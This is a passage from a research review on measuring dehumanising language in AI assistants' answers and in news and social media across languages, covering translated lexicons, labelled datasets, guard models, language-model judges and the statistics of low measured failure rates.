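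### Scoring an assistant's answers

People wrote the newspapers, speeches, posts and subtitles in all these tests. An assistant's answers cause additional problems, and nobody seems to have measured how large they are.

Assistants often repeat dehumanising language when they refuse to produce it. An assistant might write, "I won't describe the islanders as vermin, because language like that has often come before violence." A program based on word lists would find "vermin" and "violence" and could score this refusal as worse than a politely dehumanising answer. Assistants refuse most often in English, so these false alarms would raise the English score more than others. This could hide a real increase in dehumanising text in a language where the assistant seldom refuses.

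One remedy is to exclude quoted language. Engelmann and colleagues used a similar rule and did not label a passage as dehumanising if it only described someone being dehumanised. Mendelsohn and colleagues kept quotations in because a newspaper chooses whom to quote. Either choice causes problems with assistants, which often attribute opinions to unnamed people. "Some observers consider the islanders less capable of planning ahead, though this is debated" reports a view without endorsing it, but still passes it on to the reader. A rule that exempts the refusal could also exempt this sentence.

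These measures can also miss dehumanising language that is polite. "The islanders are a cheerful, affectionate people who are happiest when others make the decisions" would have a high valence and contains no slur or animal comparison, but it portrays adults as children. The framework's agency measure is meant to detect this kind of claim, but it relies on verbs, and the verb that goes with "islanders" here is "are", which indicates little about agency. A language model acting as a judge could recognise the problem if its instructions covered denied traits. However, if the same model is both judge and assistant, it may fail to flag a sentence that it would produce itself.

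Answers also tend to be much longer than posts. Under Mendelsohn and Budak's formula, a single metaphor adds 0.51 to the score of a six-word tweet but 0.18 to that of a 300-word answer. Average valence has the same weakness, because one negative sentence barely changes the average of a long, pleasant text. A tester could score each sentence separately, but answers usually refer to the group as "they" after the first mention. The verb measures and the masked-word method search for the group's name, so they would skip those sentences, and a judge shown only "they are happiest when others decide" could not identify the group.

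## Moving a dehumanisation lexicon into another language

Mendelsohn and colleagues left other languages to future work. As of October 2026, the closest adaptation of their framework appears to be for Slovene, which has about two million speakers. Caporusso, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Analysis of the Dehumanisation of Migrants from Syria and Ukraine*, used it to compare news coverage of the two groups. In related work, Zhu, Paccosi and van Erp (2025), in *Tracing Colonial Discourse in Dutch Historical Newspapers*, used word vectors to follow Dutch colonial terms from 1860 to 1960, though apparently without Mendelsohn and colleagues' framework.

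Slovene is a favourable case for moving a lexicon because it already has good language software and plenty of digital news. Any problems in Slovene are likely to be worse in Amharic or Yoruba.

### Building the Slovene lists

The English framework averages people's ratings of how pleasant words are (their valence). No comparable Slovene lexicon existed, so Caporusso and colleagues assembled one. They started with about 14,000 words from a Slovene version of a related English emotion lexicon. Daelemans, Ljubešić and colleagues (2020) had produced that version by checking and correcting automatic translations. Caporusso and colleagues gave each Slovene word the valence score of its English original.

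They then added 5,931 English entries that the Slovene lexicon lacked. They translated these with a wordnet, a database that groups words by meaning and links them across languages. Where the wordnet had no match, they kept an existing machine translation. The finished lexicon has 19,998 entries.

Human checking makes a large difference in Slovene. In the emotion lexicon, the checkers completely changed 61% of the automatic translations of emotional words, compared with 13% in the Dutch version. If the automatic translations of the later entries were as poor, most of the unchecked ones would need changing too. Caporusso and colleagues don't say how many translations went unchecked.

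For moral disgust, they translated an English word list and used word frequencies to decide which words to keep. They also meant to remove words about disease, because Covid-19 could have changed how newspapers used them. They report 76 terms, but the published list has 70, and five of those still concern infection or contagion. Removing disease words also makes the list less able to detect a common form of dehumanisation, which is calling people a disease.

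The vermin list has 23 translated words, including those for rat, louse, locust and cockroach. A third list has six words for migrants and refugees, all masculine. Caporusso and colleagues left out the feminine forms because these were rare and appeared almost only in the later articles. They also left out adjectives, partly because of phrases such as *migrantski val* ("migrant wave"), which they consider inherently dehumanising.

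Slovene words change their endings according to their grammatical role. *Begunec* (refugee) can become *begunca*, *beguncu* or *begunci*, and a program searching only for the dictionary form would miss these. Caporusso and colleagues therefore lemmatised the text, converting every word to its dictionary form. This reduced the vocabulary of the word-vector model they started from by 58%, from 572,261 forms to 242,262.

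### Testing whether two sets of articles differ

The articles came from 29 Slovene outlets. About 8,500 appeared from August 2015 to April 2016, after the war in Syria had driven many people to Europe, and a similar number from February 2022 to March 2023, during the war in Ukraine. Each set had more than eight million words.

Caporusso and colleagues trained separate word vectors on each set and measured how similar the migrant vector was to the disgust and vermin vectors. They also wanted to know whether a change in similarity was larger than chance would produce. Their test starts with 1,000 random words that occur in both sets. For each word w, it subtracts one cosine similarity from another:

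d(w) = cos(w, migrant) − cos(w, disgust)

If "bridge" had a similarity of 0.30 to the migrant vector and 0.10 to the disgust vector, its d would be 0.20. When the migrant and disgust vectors are close together, these differences are all near zero. Each set of articles gives 1,000 differences, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two distributions:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Here F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of differences at or below x in the first and second sets. Suppose four words have differences of −0.2, −0.1, 0 and 0.1 in the first set and 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the second. Half of the first set's differences are below zero and none of the second's are, which gives a gap of 0.5. No other value of x gives a larger gap, so D = 0.5.

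Coordinates from two separately trained models may not line up, so the method avoids comparing them. But it tests whether the whole pattern of differences has changed, not specifically whether migrants moved closer to disgust. Significance also depends on how many random words the researcher picks. For the same articles, D has to exceed about 0.061 to be significant at the 5% level with 1,000 words, but only about 0.019 with 10,000.

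### Migrants after the wars in Syria and Ukraine

Caporusso and colleagues expected the earlier articles to be more dehumanising. They also expected the later articles to be less dehumanising towards Ukrainian migrants than towards others, so they split those articles into paragraphs that mentioned Ukraine and paragraphs that didn't. The table shows how similar the migrant vector was to the other two vectors.

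| Text | Moral disgust | Vermin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | −0.036 | 0.064 |
| 2022–23 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| 2022–23, paragraphs mentioning Ukraine | 0.038 | 0.162 |
| 2022–23, other paragraphs | 0.068 | 0.056 |

Both similarities rose significantly between the two periods, contrary to the first expectation. Within the later period, migrants were significantly less closely associated with disgust in the paragraphs mentioning Ukraine. They were more closely associated with vermin in those paragraphs, but this difference of 0.106, the largest in the table, was not significant (D = 0.05). The vermin increase between the periods was only 0.036 but was highly significant (D = 0.122). The raw similarities and the test evidently measure different things.

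The conclusion that Slovene news dehumanised Ukrainians less than other migrants therefore depends only on the disgust measure. The paragraphs that mentioned Ukraine were also somewhat more positive, but a positive tone is not the same as humanising language. Sorting paragraphs by whether they mention Ukraine is also imprecise, because a paragraph about Ukrainian refugees may not repeat the country's name.

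Even the rise in disgust can be explained without dehumanisation. The later articles appeared while Covid-19 was still in the news, and the words for infection remained on the list. The list also includes the word for prostitution and *beda*, which Caporusso and colleagues count as a disgust word but which can simply mean destitution. Sympathetic reports about poverty or trafficking among refugees would contain both. Similarly, the Slovene word for "animal" was among the ten words closest to "migrant" in the paragraphs about Ukraine. Caporusso and colleagues call this very dehumanising, but stories about refugees who fled with their pets could produce the same result.

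A control group would help to rule out some of these explanations, but the study has none. If firefighters had also moved closer to disgust, for instance, the change would have little to do with migrants. A later master's thesis, *Computational Analysis of Socially Biased and Dehumanising Discourse* (Caporusso, 2024), does include control groups. It used the same disgust measure and test to compare Slovene outlets whose readers are left-wing, centrist or right-wing. The groups of interest were migrants and LGBTQIA+ people, and the controls were retirees and firefighters, whom all the outlets were expected to treat similarly.

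Seven of the 18 comparisons for the control groups were significant, as many as for migrants and LGBTQIA+ people. The largest value of D was for female retirees. Caporusso concedes that prejudice against old people makes retirees a poor control, but four of the seven significant results were for firefighters. A significant result on this test is therefore weak evidence of dehumanisation.

### The translated lexicon and a multilingual model

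Caporusso and colleagues also scored the valence of each paragraph with XLM-RoBERTa, a language model that other researchers had trained on valence ratings in 18 languages. Slovene wasn't one of the 18, but it was in the model's pretraining data, so the model could apply what it had learned from the other languages. The model also didn't require lemmatisation.

For each method, a native speaker read the 20 paragraphs scored most positive and the 20 scored most negative, and judged the attitude to migrants in each.

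| | Translated lexicon | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive paragraphs that favoured migrants | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Most negative paragraphs that were hostile to migrants | 9 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The model did better on positive paragraphs, and its scores were more spread out than the lexicon's, which clustered around the average. Both were wrong more often than right on negative paragraphs. Seven of the model's 20 most negative paragraphs, and three of the lexicon's, were sympathetic accounts of war or mistreatment. Mendelsohn and colleagues found the same fault in English, so neither translation nor a newer model had removed it.

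With one reader and 20 paragraphs per cell, the difference between nine and seven means little. The sample also covered only extreme scores, so it doesn't show how well either method ranks ordinary paragraphs. Caporusso and colleagues reasonably preferred the model because it took more account of context.

Scoring single words still required the lexicon, which contained only 20% to 34% of the 500 words closest to "migrant" in each collection. Caporusso and colleagues looked for denial of agency by averaging ratings of how much control each of these words suggests. They found no significant differences, but with up to four-fifths of the words missing, this result is almost no evidence either way.

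### What a translated list leaves out

Translating a lexicon can produce a first draft of the new word list. It works best for words with a plain meaning, such as "rat" or "louse", and a native speaker can quickly remove the mistakes. But translation can't show how people feel about a word in the new language.

Saif Mohammad used Google Translate to make versions of his English valence lexicon in more than 100 languages, which are available on the web page for *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon*. His rationale was that most emotional associations are stable across languages. That assumption is riskier for the names of social groups than for words like "war" and "happiness". A lexicon that copies English scores would give the Slovene word *homoseksualec* the same low rating as "homosexual", and a tester could mistake the attitudes of English-speaking raters for those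 of Slovene writers.

Moral vocabulary may not transfer neatly either. *MFTCXplain* (2025), which labelled tweets by moral category, found that the words associated with virtues and vices grouped differently in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. A list of disgust words translated from English keeps the English grouping, which may not fit the other language.

The English vermin list omits other comparisons. Caporusso cites research showing that Slovene writers often describe migration in terms of floods, containers and beasts, none of which it covers. The list includes cockroaches but not snakes, and Rwandan propagandists called Tutsis both (*inyenzi* and *inzoka*). Even when a translated list has the right animal, it treats the word like any other pest name, although after a genocide a single use can be a threat. Comparisons with demons or evil spirits would need a separate list, and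 nobody appears to have built one for measuring dehumanisation.

Grammar can also express contempt. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest adding features such as the English definite plural ("the gays"), which can make a group sound uniform and alien. Slovene has no articles, so a tester would have to find out whether and how Slovene speakers create that effect.

Researchers who start from local usage find things that the original lists omit. Stamou, Alexiou and colleagues (2022), in *Cleansing & expanding the HURTLEX(el) with a multidimensional categorization of offensive words*, revised the Greek part of a multilingual lexicon of offensive words. After two rounds of annotation they had 737 words, some involving social and cultural themes outside the lexicon's original categories.

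A tester could avoid foreign word lists by translating the texts into English. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this a good strategy for detection but warns that it can lose social and cultural context. When Lemofouet and colleagues translated from English into Hausa with Google Translate, it softened harmful language. If it did the same from Hausa into English, an English instrument would score the translation too low.

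### "The wonderful ones" in Sudan

The hardest words to list are those that were harmless until recently. For *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis*, Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues (2026) worked with peacebuilders in Sudan to label social-media posts about the war there. By then, people were using an Arabic term meaning "the wonderful ones" as ethnic abuse. Cheboi and colleagues write that even a native speaker could miss this if they weren't following the online conversation closely.

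When the word for "wonderful" is used as an insult, a translated valence lexicon would rate the post as kinder, because it scores the word as very pleasant. Adding the word to a list of slurs would catch the abuse but also flag people who really meant "wonderful". Word vectors could do better, because a term that often appears beside insults gets a vector similar to theirs, but only if the tester has a large and recent collection of posts.

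The peacebuilders had relied on a keyword program, which Cheboi and colleagues tested on 4,645 posts, 355 of them hateful. The program found 9.9% of the hateful posts, or about 35. Only 13.1% of the posts it flagged were hateful, not much better than the 7.6% expected from flagging posts at random. A classifier trained on the peacebuilders' labels found 38.8% of the hateful posts, and 42.5% of the posts it flagged were hateful.

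These figures concern hate speech in general, and Cheboi and colleagues don't explain how the keyword list was compiled. It may well have been a local list, so its failure can't be attributed to translation. But the failure does show how little a word list can detect when writers change their vocabulary to avoid moderators. Cheboi and colleagues warn that even a trained classifier may be out of date within months.

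An assistant trained on older Arabic text may not have learned the term's new meaning, in which case it is unlikely to use the term as abuse unprompted. But if a user asks it for a post about "the wonderful ones", neither the assistant nor an outdated instrument would detect the abuse.

### Languages with fewer tools

Producing a translated list now takes almost no effort. *Lexicography Saves Lives (LSL)* (2024) describes a dictionary of suicide-related language that researchers machine-translated into 200 languages, though people evaluated the translations in only five.

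Checking takes the most time. In a language with no validated emotion lexicon and no wordnet, someone would have to check all 20,000 valence entries, which would take one person about 330 hours at one minute each. A smaller lexicon would reduce the work. *TriLex* (2025), for instance, started from 6,646 entries in French and Ciluba, a Congolese language, and extended them to South African languages with machine translation and manual checks. But fewer entries would leave even more words without a score, and the Slovene lexicon already lacked most of the words that mattered.

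Finding local terms takes further work. For *ArabDiscrim* (2026), a collection of Arabic Facebook posts about racism and discrimination, two native speakers each reviewed 58,612 posts to find recurring vocabulary. At ten seconds a post, that would take each of them about 160 hours. A separate web search for dialect terms produced 480 candidates, of which the researchers kept 87. As a rough estimate, checking a full valence lexicon and searching for local terms would take two people about 1,000 hours combined, or half a year's work for one person.

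That does not include a lemmatiser. For a short list, a linguist could write out every form of each word by hand. Cruder shortcuts that work in Slovene may fail in other languages. Caporusso and colleagues collected their articles by searching for word beginnings, such as *begunc-*. In Swahili, "refugee" is *mkimbizi* and "refugees" is *wakimbizi*, so the beginning of the word changes.

The shortage of text is harder to overcome. The Slovene study used two sets of news articles about migration, 17 million words in total, as well as existing word vectors for Slovene. A tester applying the same method to an assistant would need about 28,000 answers of 300 words each, all about one group, to match just one of those sets. An assistant can generate that much text, but the answers would probably be repetitive, and if it writes the language badly, the vectors would reflect its mistakes.

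Native speakers are scarce, and their time may be better spent labelling examples than adapting a lexicon. In Sudan, at least three people labelled each of 8,746 posts, judging the whole post in context. Even at thirty seconds a label, that took about 220 hours, plus time spent discussing disagreements.

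## Labelled data and classifiers outside English

A tester can ask native speakers to read texts in their own language and label the dehumanising ones, instead of translating a word list. The tester can then use the labels to train a classifier, or to measure how often a language model acting as judge agrees with people. Assenmacher and colleagues found that existing resources of this kind were almost exclusively in English, and their own collection adds German. *Computational Analysis of Dehumanization of Ukrainians on Russian Social Media* (Burovova and Romanyshyn, 2024) uses labelled sentences in Russian. *Dehumanisation in Russian and Ukrainian Telegram in 2022* (Chernenko, 2025) presents early results for posts in both countries' channels.

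Broader collections cover many more languages and include dehumanisation as one label among several. *POLAR* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2025) contains texts about divisive subjects in 22 languages. For most of these languages, annotators labelled the texts for six hostile tactics, including dehumanisation. The HateCheck family of short test sentences for hate-speech detectors includes a test for explicit dehumanisation. *SEAHateCheck* is a version for Southeast Asia.

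| Source | Languages | Size | What people labelled | Agreement | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assenmacher and colleagues | English, German | 8,000 posts in each | All four forms of dehumanisation | Explicit: 0.39 English, 0.48 German. Implicit: 0.29 and 0.44 | 0.77 in English, average over the four forms |
| Burovova and Romanyshyn | Russian | 4,111 sentences | Dehumanisation of Ukrainians | 0.85 and 0.97 in two phases | 0.85 |
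| Chernenko | Russian, Ukrainian | 833,423 posts, plus a hand-labelled test set of 225 | Blatant dehumanisation of the other side | Not reported | Not reported |
| Naseem and colleagues | 18 with a dehumanisation label | 92,668 texts | Six tactics, including dehumanisation | 0.10 to 0.83, one figure per language | 0.51 to 0.78, average over the six tactics |
| *SEAHateCheck* | Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai, Vietnamese | 655 sentence templates in each | Hateful or not | 0.85 | 0.82 to 0.89, for hate in general |

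The agreement figures come from different statistics, so they are only roughly comparable. Only the first two rows give an F1 for dehumanisation itself.

### German

Assenmacher and colleagues searched Twitter and Reddit for posts that resembled examples of each form of dehumanisation. Three crowdworkers then labelled each selected post. Their agreement depended heavily on what they had to recognise.

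| What annotators had to recognise | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit animalistic | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| – comparison with an animal | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| – comparison with a subhuman creature | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Explicit mechanistic | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Implicit animalistic | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| – unintelligent | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| – childlike | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Implicit mechanistic | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| – cold | 0.16 | 0.26 |
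| – interchangeable | 0.10 | 0.14 |

People agreed fairly well on animal comparisons but only slightly better than chance on whether a post portrayed a group as cold or interchangeable. For example, "The islanders are cold people, and one is much like another" portrays a group as both. Nobody can show that an instrument is accurate on such sentences while people disagree this much about the right answer.

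Annotators agreed more in German than in English in most categories, but that doesn't prove that the German labels are better. German-speaking annotators were so scarce that Assenmacher and colleagues couldn't require an approval rating above 98% on earlier tasks, as they had for English. They recruited 292 people for German and 741 for English, and let individual German annotators label the same form up to three times. Recruitment will probably be much harder in Khmer or Yoruba.

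For the test set, three of the researchers labelled the posts and settled their disagreements by discussion. Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned on the crowdworkers' labels had the best average F1, 0.77, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.73 with examples in its prompt. These averages appear to be for English. Assenmacher and colleagues present the German scores only in a chart and describe the trend as similar. Explicit mechanistic dehumanisation was hard to model in German because the training data had only 233 examples of it, compared with 508 in English.

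Assenmacher and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 models on one language, tested them on the other, and reported results for the two explicit forms. These models did about as well as models trained on the test language. On German mechanistic posts, the English-trained model beat the German-trained one, which they attribute to the shortage of German examples. A developer might therefore be able to extend a classifier to a new language without labelling thousands of posts in it. But English and German are closely related and both have plenty of text, so the result is weak evidence about Amharic. It also doesn't show whether detection of the implicit forms, which people find harder to recognise, carries over between languages.

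The trained models would probably have trouble with an assistant's refusals because, on the implicit forms, they struggled with posts that repeat a demeaning claim to reject it. One such post said a description would make people brainless sheep and then disagreed with it.

### Russian and Ukrainian

Burovova and Romanyshyn took their sentences from posts published between 2015 and 2022 on 299 popular Russian political and news channels on Telegram, a messaging service. Nine Ukrainian volunteers judged whether each sentence reduced Ukrainians to objects or to beings without distinctive human characteristics. They labelled 39% of the sentences as dehumanising. A fifth of the sentences were labelled by two people, and agreement on those was far higher than in the German and English data.

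The narrower task probably explains much of the difference. All the sentences concerned one target group, and the researchers used automatic filters to find ones that mentioned Ukrainians negatively. Many of the insults were fixed coinages, such as a compound of the Russian words for "pig" and "Reich", which anyone who knows them can easily spot. Burovova and Romanyshyn chose Ukrainian annotators because Russian speakers from other countries would have missed such references. Russian annotators might have judged differently from Ukrainians what counts as dehumanising, so agreement among Ukrainians doesn't settle the question.

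The best classifier, SpERT, marks the dehumanising words within a sentence. Its overall F1 was 0.85, compared with 0.82 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.80 for a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. The differences were much larger on subtle cases, where SpERT scored 0.82, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.65 and the support vector machine 0.51. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores may be slightly inflated, because the researchers tried 80 combinations of instructions and reported the best.

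A "subtle" sentence here dehumanises through metaphor or style instead of an insulting name for the group. It need not be polite, and the filter for negative tone would have removed much polite text. SpERT has therefore been validated for hostile Russian writing about Ukrainians, but nobody has shown that it works for Russian writing about other groups, such as Central Asian migrants. Burovova and Romanyshyn share the data and the model only on request, to prevent misuse, which slows independent checks.

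Chernenko's collection is much larger but includes very few human labels. It contains 403,548 posts from 90 Russian channels and 429,875 from 95 Ukrainian ones, posted in the two months before and the two months after the full-scale invasion of February 2022. The preliminary labels came from a dictionary of derogatory terms. By this measure, the share of posts about the other side that were dehumanising rose from 5.3% to 14.6% in the Russian channels and from 5.6% to 12.2% in the Ukrainian ones.

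A rise after an invasion is plausible, but Chernenko doesn't report how accurate the dictionary is, and it would also count a post that quoted an insult to object to it. The 225 hand-labelled posts were meant for refining the instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose classification was still unfinished. The paper therefore provides a promising collection of Ukrainian text and a word list, but no measurement tool whose accuracy is known.

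### Dehumanisation labels in 18 languages

POLAR has dehumanisation labels for 18 of its 22 languages, all except Italian, Russian, Burmese and Polish, which weakens the claim that labelled data hardly exists outside English. Annotators applied the label to 10,664 of the 92,668 texts in those 18 languages (11.5%), though the number of labelled examples varies widely between languages. Naseem and colleagues searched for keywords about wars, elections and other disputes, so the 11.5% is not an estimate of how common dehumanisation is online.

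| Language | Texts | Labelled dehumanising | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 5,346 | 2,973 | 55.6% |
| Swahili | 10,487 | 1,340 | 12.8% |
| Amharic | 4,999 | 657 | 13.1% |
| English | 4,834 | 586 | 12.1% |
| Hausa | 5,477 | 193 | 3.5% |
| Khmer | 9,960 | 122 | 1.2% |
| Odia | 3,552 | 24 | 0.7% |

Urdu supplies more than a quarter of all the dehumanisation labels, but those labels are hard to trust. Annotators judged 3,714 Urdu posts to be polarised and applied each of the six tactics to at least 80% of them. A classifier can't learn to separate dehumanisation from other hostility when nearly every hostile post has the label. Odia, spoken in eastern India, has too few dehumanising texts. Naseem and colleagues reserved 20% of each language's data for testing, so the Odia test set contains only about five.

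The Amharic labels look more useful. Many of the posts concern the war in Tigray, and annotator agreement was 0.59, compared with 0.39 in English and 0.10 in German. A judge that needs no training could classify all 657 dehumanising posts, enough to measure a sensitivity of around 80% to within about three percentage points. The labels would add some error, since the agreement figure covers the annotation as a whole, not dehumanisation specifically.

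The annotation procedure favours crude examples. Annotators first decided whether a text was polarised, meaning it showed hostility or intolerance between groups, and considered the tactics only if it was. A friendly paragraph that portrayed a group as childlike might never have reached the second step. The written definition of dehumanisation covers denials of dignity and individuality, but the example in the guidelines compares people to cockroaches.

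Naseem and colleagues report detection scores averaged over all six tactics. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the best scores in English (69.4), Amharic (61.5) and Swahili (61.1). The best score in Hausa was 51.0. The size of these figures suggests that they average the F1 for a tactic's presence with the F1 for its absence. If so, a model that never flagged anything in Hausa would score about 49, only slightly below the best model. These averages don't show how well a model detects dehumanisation, which could be easier or harder to detect than the other five tactics.

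### Test sentences from HateCheck

The original HateCheck, published in 2021, is a set of English sentences that each test one ability of a hate speech detector. Some express a particular kind of hate, and others are harmless but use similar words. A detector that responds only to vocabulary catches the hateful sentences but wrongly flags the harmless ones. In 2022, Multilingual HateCheck added ten languages, which SEAHateCheck describes as high-resource. A sister project, SGHateCheck, covers Malay, Tamil, Mandarin and Singlish, and SEAHateCheck added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese.

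A detector passes the dehumanisation test if it labels the sentence hateful, whatever the reason. Even a perfect score therefore wouldn't show that it can distinguish dehumanisation from an ordinary insult. The test can still show that a detector misses comparisons of people to vermin in a particular language.

In SEAHateCheck, that sort of failure seems uncommon in the stronger models. Most models did well on explicit hate such as threats and slurs, but their results were uneven on implicit derogation, particularly where it relied on local idiom. Without extra training, OpenAI's o3 was the best model in all four new languages. Its F1 scores for hate in general were 89.0 in Indonesian, 87.6 in Vietnamese, 82.6 in Tagalog and 80.2 in Thai. In Tamil, it scored 86.0, while Seallm, a model built for Southeast Asia, scored 54.9.

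Models did worst on sentences that quote or mention hate to condemn it. Training on labelled social-media posts helped, but several models still scored below chance on these tests. In Indonesian, the same training made some models worse at detecting implicit derogation, probably because the posts contained mostly open abuse. A detector with these weaknesses could flag an assistant's refusal in Thai as hateful and pass a politely demeaning answer.

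Like translated word lists, the sentences can include only comparisons that someone thought of in English. Language models drafted most of them from the 655 English templates, and native speakers then edited the drafts into natural-sounding sentences. SEAHateCheck's model-generated sentences were meant to be more local, but they are less reliable. In Indonesian, annotators gave them only 0.47 out of 1 for matching their intended test, so a generated "dehumanisation" sentence may well contain some other kind of hate.

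The largest resource for African languages is AfriHate, which Muhammad and colleagues published in 2025. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, describe it as a set of hate-speech and abuse datasets in fifteen languages, labelled by native speakers who know the regional culture. Its labels cover hate and abuse but not dehumanisation. A researcher could save much work by asking native speakers which of its hateful posts dehumanise people, but this would miss any dehumanising post that the first annotators considered harmless.

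### Guard models compared with native speakers

Guard models are meant to make all this labelling unnecessary. According to Sabadin and colleagues, PolyGuard is claimed to cover 17 languages and Qwen3Guard 119, but much of their multilingual training data is machine-translated English safety data. These are the two models that gave widely different results for Japanese refusals when Aziz and colleagues used them.

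In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues published a test of five open systems in eleven languages, using public test sentences that contrast hateful statements with similar but harmless ones. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models. The researchers compared the systems' accuracy with that of an individual native speaker on the same sentences.

The native speaker's score is balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of hateful sentences and the percentage of harmless sentences labelled correctly. Someone who gets 90% of the hateful sentences and 80% of the harmless ones right has a balanced accuracy of 85%. The system's score is the AUC, which here measures how well it ranks hateful sentences above harmless ones. The system falls short if its AUC is lower than the native speaker's balanced accuracy and the 95% confidence interval for the difference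 excludes zero. This comparison favours the system, because the AUC reflects its whole ranking, while the person's score reflects only one yes-or-no answer per sentence.

The systems fell short of a native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The other four may not match a native speaker either, because a system isn't counted as falling short when its result is too uncertain to tell. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. They did poorly in Arabic even though it has far more digital text than Amharic or Khmer, so the fact that a guard model is listed as supporting a language is poor evidence that it works in that language.

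Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, an online-safety company that could benefit if existing moderation tools look inadequate. Other researchers can check the result because the systems are open and the test sentences are public. The result concerns hate speech as a whole. The harmless sentences that resemble hate speech are deliberately difficult, so the systems would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary text. Implicit dehumanisation could be even harder to detect. Sabadin and colleagues cite RTP-LX, a study of 28 languages in which language models acting as judges had trouble with subtle content such as microaggressions.

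A judge can also fail by giving nearly every text the same answer. In POLAR, annotators labelled 91% of the Khmer texts polarised, with an agreement of 0.83. Seven language models given the same task, with no examples in their prompts, scored between 8.7 and 13.3 out of 100. Labelling every text "not polarised" would score about 8.4, so the models must have chosen that label almost every time. Errors in the Khmer labels may partly explain the low scores, since 91% is surprisingly high for a collection that includes news sites and Wikipedia. Either way, a tester who relied on these models would have concluded that Khmer speakers almost never write polarised text.

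### The language of the judge's instructions

A tester who uses a language model to judge text must also decide whether to write the model's instructions in English or in the language of the text. The little evidence on dehumanisation doesn't isolate the effect of this choice.

Burovova and Romanyshyn gave GPT-3.5 Turbo some definitions in English and some in Ukrainian. On sentences with an insulting name for Ukrainians, the model did better on average with the original Ukrainian guidelines. But those guidelines contained examples, and the researchers think the model matched the sentences to similar phrases in them, so the examples may have helped more than the language did.

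Naseem and colleagues wrote all the instructions in English and tested the effect of adding three examples in the language of the text. The examples changed GPT-OSS-120B's average score on the six tactics by less than two points in English, Amharic, Swahili and Hausa. In detecting polarisation in Urdu, GPT-4.1 Nano scored 72.0 without examples and 73.8 with them. The dramatic improvement that Naseem and colleagues report for this task, from 41.0 to 73.8, compares GPT-4.1 Nano's score with a different model's.

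Average scores can also stay the same while many individual verdicts change. A tester could measure the effect of instruction language directly by giving a judge the same texts twice, with instructions that differ only in language, and counting the verdicts that change. Until someone does this, scores from different studies are hard to compare. For example, SEAHateCheck used instructions specific to each language, while POLAR used English ones.

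### Where a validated instrument exists

Researchers have checked English instruments for all four forms of dehumanisation against human labels, though the labels for the implicit forms are not very reliable. German also has such instruments for all four forms, but little data on explicit mechanistic dehumanisation. Russian has one, for hostile text about a single group. All three languages are high-resource, and all the tests used social-media posts rather than an assistant's answers.

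Another 16 languages, including Amharic, Swahili, Khmer and Hausa, have dehumanisation labels in POLAR but no published score for dehumanisation alone. For Tamil, Thai and the other languages in the HateCheck family that POLAR doesn't cover, testers have sentences they can use to check only for explicit dehumanisation. None of the collections with a dehumanisation label includes Yoruba or Sinhala, and the Burmese texts in POLAR don't have that label.

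Amharic and Tamil therefore need different work. In Amharic, a researcher could run a judge on the labelled posts and publish its sensitivity and specificity within days, at least for hostile text. In Tamil, native speakers would first have to collect and label real examples. Both languages also need labelled examples of polite, assistant-like text before anyone could trust a low score for implicit dehumanisation.

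## How a near-zero score can hide a high rate

A tester who finds no dehumanising answers in Amharic or Tamil may have run too few prompts or used an instrument that misses most dehumanising text. Simple arithmetic shows how high the true rate could be in each case.

### No failures in 300 answers

With a perfect instrument, sampling is the only problem. If an assistant dehumanises people in a share p of its answers, the chance that n independent answers contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

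(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A result of 0 failures in 300 answers is compatible with a true rate of 1%, or 10,000 dehumanising answers in every million. The bound applies only to the kind of request tested. If all 300 prompts are requests for comparisons to vermin, the result doesn't measure how often the assistant fails on polite requests.

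Test sets often contain many versions of one sentence, with only the name of the group changed. An assistant that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the extra versions add little information. A standard adjustment replaces n with a smaller, effective number:

effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of versions of each template and r is the correlation between answers to the same template. Suppose 300 prompts come from 20 templates with 15 versions each. If r is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 38 independent prompts, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 8%. If all versions of a template always gave the same result, the bound would be 15%. The same problem arises when one prompt is run many times.

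This affects real test sets, including the one Sabadin and colleagues used, which has about 140 examples of implicit hate per language drawn from only about 20 templates. They would expect chance alone to produce a gap between the best- and worst-served languages about 1.7 times as large as with independent sentences, roughly as if the set had a third as many sentences.

### Adding the instrument's mistakes

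A real instrument misses some dehumanising answers and flags some harmless ones. If its sensitivity is s and its specificity is c, the measured rate m is:

m = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)

The first term covers the dehumanising answers the instrument detects, and the second covers its false alarms. The invented figures below show what can happen in 10,000 answers.

| | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
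| True rate, p | 0.2% | 4% |
| Sensitivity, s | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Specificity, c | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| Dehumanising answers | 20 | 400 |
| Dehumanising answers caught | 17 | 40 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 50 | 19 |
| Measured rate, m | 0.67% | 0.59% |

The assistant looks slightly safer in the second language than in English, although its true rate of dehumanising answers is twenty times higher there. Most of the answers flagged in English are false alarms, and an assistant that never dehumanised anyone would still score 0.5%. In the second language, the instrument misses 360 of the 400 dehumanising answers.

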